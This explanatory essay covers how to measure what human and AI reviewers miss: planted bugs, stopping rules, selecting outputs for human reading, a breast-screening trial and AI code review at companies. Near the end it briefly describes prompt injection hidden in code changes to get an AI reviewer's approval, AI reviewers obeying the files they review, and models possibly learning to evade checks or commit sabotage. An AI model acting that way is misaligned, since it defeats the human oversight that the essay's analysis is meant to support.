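Planting defects is especially useful when reviewers tend to miss the same defects, because it measures the whole group's recall directly. A blind spot that every reviewer shares will lower the score, provided that some of the planted defects fall in it. But ten planted defects give only a rough estimate. Catching eight of them is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 44% to 97%, which would put the number of natural defects between 12 and 27.

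The main weakness is that planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. If the 12 natural defects that reviewers found were only half of the total, 12 would remain, not three.

Mahmud tested this with 12 AI models and 42 hardware designs. Each model reviewed each design once with a real bug that an AI had made while writing it and once with a planted bug that changed a single operation. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (94% recall) and 9 of 504 planted ones (98% recall). A team relying on the planted bugs would therefore expect only about a third as many misses as actually occurred. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out, while a bug written by an AI is part of code that looks right throughout.

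The models in this experiment also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every planted defect, so a test also needs to include correct work.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* reports a much larger gap: the best model's F1 score was 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real code changes. But the real changes had a median length of 117 lines, compared with five for the planted ones. The researchers also counted every part of the code that a repair altered as a bug location. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much harder natural bugs are to find. Mahmud's comparison is more convincing because the designs were the same.

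Some evidence suggests that planted bugs can at least look natural. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of Python experience could not reliably tell AI-planted bugs from natural ones. However, they were judging programs they knew to be faulty, which is different from finding the faults. Planted bugs also vary widely in realism. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of bugs planted in machine-learning code from 1 to 5. The lowest-rated bugs are open sabotage with invented comments to justify it, while the highest-rated resemble honest mistakes.

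One remedy is to put back real defects that were found earlier in the same work. The documents Briand and colleagues used had such defects. These should be about as hard to find as other natural defects that people have caught. But because someone has already caught them, they may not include the hardest ones.

A team also needs many different planted defects, because extra readings of the same few add little information. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, compared four AI review set-ups on eight planted defects, with three runs each. In 21 of the 32 combinations of defect and set-up, either all three runs found the defect or none did.

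One set-up succeeded in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. This difference would be statistically significant if all the runs were independent (p = 0.017), but it was not significant when Kwon treated the eight defects as the units of analysis (p = 0.0625). Kwon estimates that a useful comparison would need 12 to 25 defects.

### When to stop

An overlap estimate is better for predicting what another similar reader would find than for estimating how many defects are left. In the program with 100 defects, half of them hard, the simple formula gave an estimate of 14 left, with each reader having found about half of the estimated total. A team would therefore expect a third reader to find about seven more. The actual number would be about eight, although 55 defects were left. The estimate is useful for deciding whether a third reader would be worth the cost, but dangerous for deciding whether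 the program is safe to release.

Some teams prefer to stop after several readings in a row find nothing new. By the rule of three, if n readings in a row find nothing new, a team can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one finding something new is below about 3/n. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations, and notes that n must be fixed in advance and later cases must resemble earlier ones.

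The approximation needs a larger n than most reviews have. After two readings with nothing new, the exact limit is 78%, so a team has learned very little. Even 100 readings by one reviewer would show only that this reviewer was unlikely to find more. The output could still have many defects that the reviewer can't see.

Another estimate uses the defects that have come up only once. Suppose testers or users have run into defects n times in total, and s defects have come up exactly once. Then s/n estimates the share of future encounters with defects that will involve a new one. With 200 encounters and six such defects, the estimate is 3%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) shows that this estimate is, on average, slightly too high, which is the safer direction. It also gives more weight to the defects people meet often, so it is of little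 use for judging the risk from a rare defect that could do great harm.

Simpler rules have problems too. A team can inspect again when the number of defects found is far from its historical average, but Briand and colleagues point out that a low number may mean either that the work is good or that the inspection was poor. Requiring a minimum number of defects may tempt inspectors to find just enough to pass. Inspectors' own estimates may be more useful than expected. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated the share of defects they had found with a median error of zero, though individual estimates could still be wrong.

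A team can compare estimates from any rule with the defects that turn up later. This can show that an estimate was too low, but not that it was high enough. *PROBE* (2026) identified 2,445 bugs that were present in 17 software projects on a chosen date and that maintainers later fixed. This number was only a minimum, and the pattern of repairs over time set no upper limit on the total present on that date.

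## Which outputs should a person read?

A team can know that defects remain without knowing where they are. When people have time to read only some of the outputs, how they choose them affects how many errors are left in the unread ones.

### What reading a fifth of the outputs can achieve

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, derive an exact formula for what is left:

error rate among unread outputs = base rate × (1 − share of errors selected) ÷ (1 − share of outputs read)

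The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and people read 200. If their way of choosing puts 30 of the 50 wrong outputs among those 200, the 800 unread outputs contain 20 errors:

5% × (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 2.5%

If people instead choose 200 outputs at random, they can expect to pick ten wrong ones. The other 800 then contain 40 errors, so an unread output still has a 5% chance of being wrong.

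The formula counts every error that people read, including those they miss. If readers notice only half of the 30 errors they read, 35 errors get through in total instead of 20.

Gulati and Wunder tested two methods of choosing which answers to mathematics problems a person should review. Three small open models solved the problems and then judged their own answers. The first method used the probability that a model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The second used a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's internal activity while it judged. When people could review only 5% of the answers, the selected answers contained between 8% and 49% of the errors. The probe found more errors than the "yes" probability did in all six combinations of model and test.

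The share of errors found can be low even when the score is good. Llama 3.1 8B got 49% of the harder problems wrong, so reading 5% of its answers could reveal at most about a tenth of its errors. The probe selected 10.1% of the errors, so nearly every answer it picked was wrong. Raising that share much further would have required reading more answers or using a better model, not a better score.

The best score also depends on how much people can read. For Qwen2.5 7B on the easier problems, the model's own verdict ranked answers slightly better than the probe overall, but with 5% of answers selected for review, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the verdict caught 31%. A probe trained on one set of problems also always did worse on the other set, and usually worse than the model's own verdict, although some of the models' settings had changed too. A team should therefore test a score on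 its own kind of work, with the amount of reading its reviewers can do.

### Choosing by confidence or disagreement

In their fact-checking experiments, Jain and colleagues also combined the AI's verdicts with the majority verdicts of several unaided people. They kept the AI's verdict when more than 62% of its repeated runs agreed, and used the people's verdict for the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, compared with about 87.7% for the AI alone and about 80.6% for the people alone.

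The formula implies that the AI was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, and that 111 of these were among the 280 that people read. The 15% of sentences that people read therefore included 47% of the AI's errors, and the error rate among the unread sentences was 7.6%, compared with 12.3% across all sentences. But people got about 80 of their 280 sentences wrong, so about 205 errors remained, about 125 of them in sentences that nobody had read.

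When people saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, the combination reached 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because the combination reached 90.3% with a later, more experienced group that had no help. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so all these results are probably slightly better than they would be on new sentences.

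Sending people many more sentences would have made the combination worse. With a cut-off above about 74%, the combination no longer beat the AI alone, because people were replacing verdicts that were more accurate than their own. This problem arises only when people replace the AI's verdicts, and a person who only adds defects to an AI reviewer's list cannot lower its recall.

A team can also send people the outputs on which different models disagree. Kohli's nine AI judges disagreed about 681 of 1,000 sentence pairs. Those pairs included about 90% of the errors in the majority verdicts, but people would have had to read two thirds of all the pairs to check them. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

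Under either rule, an output that is wrong but looks certain never reaches a person. A team can estimate how common such outputs are by reading a random sample of the outputs it would normally skip. If three of 100 sampled outputs are wrong, the error rate among unread outputs is probably between 0.6% and 8.5%. Random sampling also offers some protection against an author, human or AI, who learns what makes an output look safe. Gulati and Wunder assume that nobody manipulates the outputs or the scores.

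### A randomised trial in breast screening

Researchers have tested a rule of this kind in a randomised trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

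The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to read the images before turning on the marks.

| | With AI support | Two readers, no AI |
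|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The trial measured what the readers missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result, either before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI-supported group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial showed, as it aimed to, that AI support would not raise the rate by 20% or more, but it did not show that AI support lowers the rate.

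AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, most of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early is the purpose of screening, but some might never have done any harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers, which suggests that many were worth finding. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*

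The 73.8% for standard reading is probably too high for the same reason. If that group had as many cancers as doctors found in the other group, its radiologists caught only about 63% of them at screening.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. It also doesn't support leaving low-scoring outputs unread, because a radiologist read every examination. The equivalent in code review would be for one person to read every change and a second person to also read the riskiest tenth.

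Norwegian screening records show why it would be risky to go further. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the AI version used in the Swedish trial gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version gave its top score to 94% of the cancers found at screening, but still to only 45% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening. Even so, a team that tests a score only on defects its reviewers already caught will probably overestimate how well the score flags the ones they miss.

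Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. In November 2026, England launched a trial due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, CNA reported in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Choosing by stakes

Confidence and risk scores estimate how likely an output is to be wrong, but not how much harm the error would do. Reading an output is worthwhile when

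chance of a defect × chance that the reader finds it × cost of missing it > cost of reading

Suppose reading a change takes 15 minutes and the reader finds half of all defects. A change to an internal report has a 10% chance of a defect that would take an hour to deal with later. Reading it saves three minutes of later work on average, so it is not worth the time. A change to the payment system has only a 2% chance of a defect, but the defect would take 100 hours to deal with. Reading that change saves an hour of later work on average, so it is worth the time even though a defect is less likely.

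The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how much harm a code change could do. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine. The company's AI reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have stopped users from logging in, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

People also need to decide which AI comments deserve their time. Under the rule that Trębacz and colleagues use for showing comments to developers, a comment breaks even when its chance of being right equals

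(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (saving + cost of a false alarm)

This threshold was 23% in the earlier example, where checking took ten minutes and a false alarm wasted five more. But checking can take much longer. In a talk, Trębacz described rejecting a comment from OpenAI's reviewer and discovering only after an hour of investigation that it was right. If every check took an hour, a comment that could save eight hours would need a 13% chance of being right. Checking one that could save only an hour would save no time overall, even if the comment were certain to be right.

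The right threshold for reporting problems therefore varies between parts of a project. OpenAI lets developers instruct its reviewer separately for each software package, so it can report only the most certain and critical defects in one and as many findings as possible in another. Trębacz and colleagues write that pointing out a typo in someone's personal research notes may do more harm than good.

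### What a fixed program can check

Deterministic checks can catch some faults without a person or an AI reviewer. These checks are fixed programs that give the same result every time, such as a test or a rule that every quantity must have a unit. Dong compared them with an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Terra, on reports of scientific results and on data tables, each with planted faults. The AI reviewer read every item four times.

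| | Items | Flagged by fixed checks | Flagged by AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that contradict their own sources | 49 | 49 | – |
| Reports with the same wrong number everywhere | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Clean reports | 74 | 0 | 12 |
| Faulty data tables | 140 | 92 | 65 |
| Clean data tables | 140 | 0 | 4 |

(The AI reviewer saw the checks' findings on the reports, so its result for the first row would not be independent.)

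The reports had to give the file and line that each number came from, and a program compared each number with that line. This check caught every contradiction between a report, its results file and the log of the calculation, but it could not catch a wrong number that appeared in all three. The AI reviewer usually caught those by working out the answer from the code. In one report, it calculated a value of 1 where all the files had 1,000.

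The two methods together flagged 112 of the 140 faulty data tables. The AI reviewer found mixed units and swapped columns that the checks had missed, but it flagged none of the 40 tables with duplicated rows or a shuffled column, because finding those faults requires comparing many rows. Each table had only 120 rows, and longer ones would probably be harder for it.

The fixed checks never flagged a clean item in either study. The AI reviewer flagged 12 reports that were supposed to be clean, but eight of them had real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

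Dong's system uses this difference to decide which outputs need a person. An output that fails a fixed check goes back to the model that wrote it. If only the AI reviewer raises a serious objection, the project can choose to send the output back or have a person decide. The weakness is that an output that passes both methods is accepted without a person reading it, as 28 of the faulty data tables would have been.

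### What people notice that AI reviewers overlook

Fixed checks need a rule, and an AI reviewer needs something to compare the work with, so neither helps much in deciding whether the work should exist. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied files that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run. These files are plain prose, and no test can show whether an instruction in them is necessary or complete.

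In reviews of 2,870 changes to such files, 25% of human reviewers' comments pointed out something missing, compared with 5% of AI reviewers' comments. AI reviewers' comments were much more often about spelling and layout (19% against 3%). Humans and AI both reviewed 139 of the changes that contained an AI-written file, and in 109 of these a person raised a substantive point that the AI had missed.

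The researchers then gave three AI reviewers 446 of the changes, along with the whole project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid points about these changes. The AI reviewers each made between 1.3% and 3.9% of the same points, and all three together made 6.9%. They did worst at judging whether an instruction was needed. People had objected to 146 instructions as trivial, and the AI reviewers made only one of those objections.

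These percentages do not measure the overall quality of the AI reviews. The list contained only points that people had made, so an AI reviewer got no credit for finding a defect that the human reviewers had missed. The researchers also did not measure how many of the 1,912 points a second group of people would have made, and human reviewers' lists often overlap very little. Some of the AI reviews were also cursory, with about a third of those from OpenAI's Codex shorter than 600 characters.

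Still, authors acted on 71% of the points that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of the ones they caught, so the missed points were not just quibbles. Yang and colleagues cite a test on ordinary code, where there is more to check against, in which single AI tools found 20% to 32% of the issues and four tools together found 41.5%. A person with an hour to spare would therefore probably add more by asking whether a change is needed and what it leaves out than by looking for inconsistencies that a program or a model can find.

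### What companies report

OpenAI has its AI reviewer read every pull request in its internal projects. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and authors change their code after 46% of those comments. One pull request can receive several comments, so the share of pull requests that needed a fix may not be 46%.

Anthropic runs its own AI code reviewer on nearly all its pull requests. Several agents search for defects in parallel, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. After the company introduced the reviewer, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. It found issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those shorter than 50 lines. It cannot approve a change, so a person still makes that decision.

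A review by this system typically costs $15 to $25, or about $20,000 for 1,000 changes, so AI review is not always cheap enough to use freely either. Anthropic assigns more agents to large or complex changes and gives trivial ones a light reading.

The companies' accuracy figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, while at OpenAI about half of the comments lead to no change in the code. A developer can ignore a comment without marking it wrong, or agree with it but decide that the fix isn't worth the trouble. Yang and colleagues cite two more measures, a resolution rate of about 40% for a tool called AutoCommenter and a 71% share of "actionable" comments for GitHub's Copilot.

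All of these figures describe comments the reviewer made, so they don't count the defects it missed. Suppose two AI reviewers each make 100 comments, 50 of which lead developers to fix a real defect. If the first reviewed code with 60 defects and the second reviewed code with 600, their recall is 83% and 8%, but management would see the same figures for both. The rise from 16% to 54% at Anthropic has the same limitation. More changes now receive comments, but the percentage doesn't measure how many defects remain in those changes or in the other 46%.

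To learn about missed defects, a company would have to trace defects that surface later to the changes that introduced them and check whether the AI reviewer had commented. It could also have people read a random sample of the changes that received no comments, without telling them that the AI had found nothing. This would reduce the risk of over-reliance, which Trębacz says OpenAI has already begun to see.

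### Should people stop reviewing code?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that companies should stop requiring a person to read every change, because AI agents can find defects, enforce a style and explain changes to colleagues more cheaply than people can. In Monperrus's view, having people review AI-written code gives a false sense of safety, because they approve whatever looks plausible and passes the tests. As AI writes code faster, the review queue grows and people read less carefully.

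The evidence for the first claim is indirect. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real projects. The agents' success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But writing a patch that passes the tests is a different skill from finding a defect that the tests do not cover. When Shen and colleagues tested the ability to find defects directly, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 25 of 55 wrong patches.

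The claim about false assurance is better supported. In Yang and colleagues' study, 72% of the changes received no substantive review from anyone, and 19% of the human comments were approvals without any scrutiny. A review requirement protects nobody if people meet it by clicking a button. That is a reason to stop requiring review everywhere and to ask for fewer, more careful readings instead.

Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible, and step in when an agent's confidence is low. The disagreement is mostly about routine changes and who decides which changes are routine. The one-line change at Anthropic looked routine to the engineer who wrote it. An AI reviewer caught the problem, which supports Monperrus, but a reviewer that missed it with high confidence would not have sent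 the change to a person.

To guard against missed defects, Monperrus proposes that several independent agents must agree before a change goes through, and that agents should learn to report their uncertainty. Requiring agreement helps less if the agents share blind spots. Monperrus acknowledges this problem for security flaws and recommends specialised reviewers for them.

Deliberate attacks are a more difficult objection. If no person reads a change, an attacker has to fool only the AI reviewer. The attacker can hide text in the change telling the AI to approve it, and Monperrus accepts that no defence fully prevents this. Yang and colleagues saw a related problem even without an attacker: AI reviewers followed the instruction files they were supposed to be checking.

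The model that wrote the code could also be the source of the problem. Trębacz and colleagues monitor whether OpenAI's model learns to write code that gets past its own checks, but they cannot measure this directly. Jain and colleagues say one reason to keep people involved in checking AI is that AI might commit sabotage. They note that people can too, but that institutions have long experience of guarding against sabotage by people. They also argue that a model can only predict the answers to questions about what people want.

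Other objections concern judgement about a system's design and its effects on users. Monperrus replies that reading individual changes was never a good way to protect either. Design documents and separate architecture reviews can deal with design, while monitoring after release and decisions about requirements can deal with effects on users. This is reasonable for organisations that do those things well, but in other projects the person who reads a change may be the only one who asks whether it should be made.

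Monperrus presents no new experiment, and a randomised trial would be the best way to test whether routine changes need a human reviewer. A company could randomly assign these changes to an AI reviewer alone or to an AI reviewer and a person, then count the serious defects found over the following months. Serious defects may be rare, so the trial would have to be large. The Swedish researchers needed about 100,000 women, recruited over 20 months, to compare rates of fewer than two interval cancers per thousand. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was reading more than 100,000 pull requests from outside the company every day.
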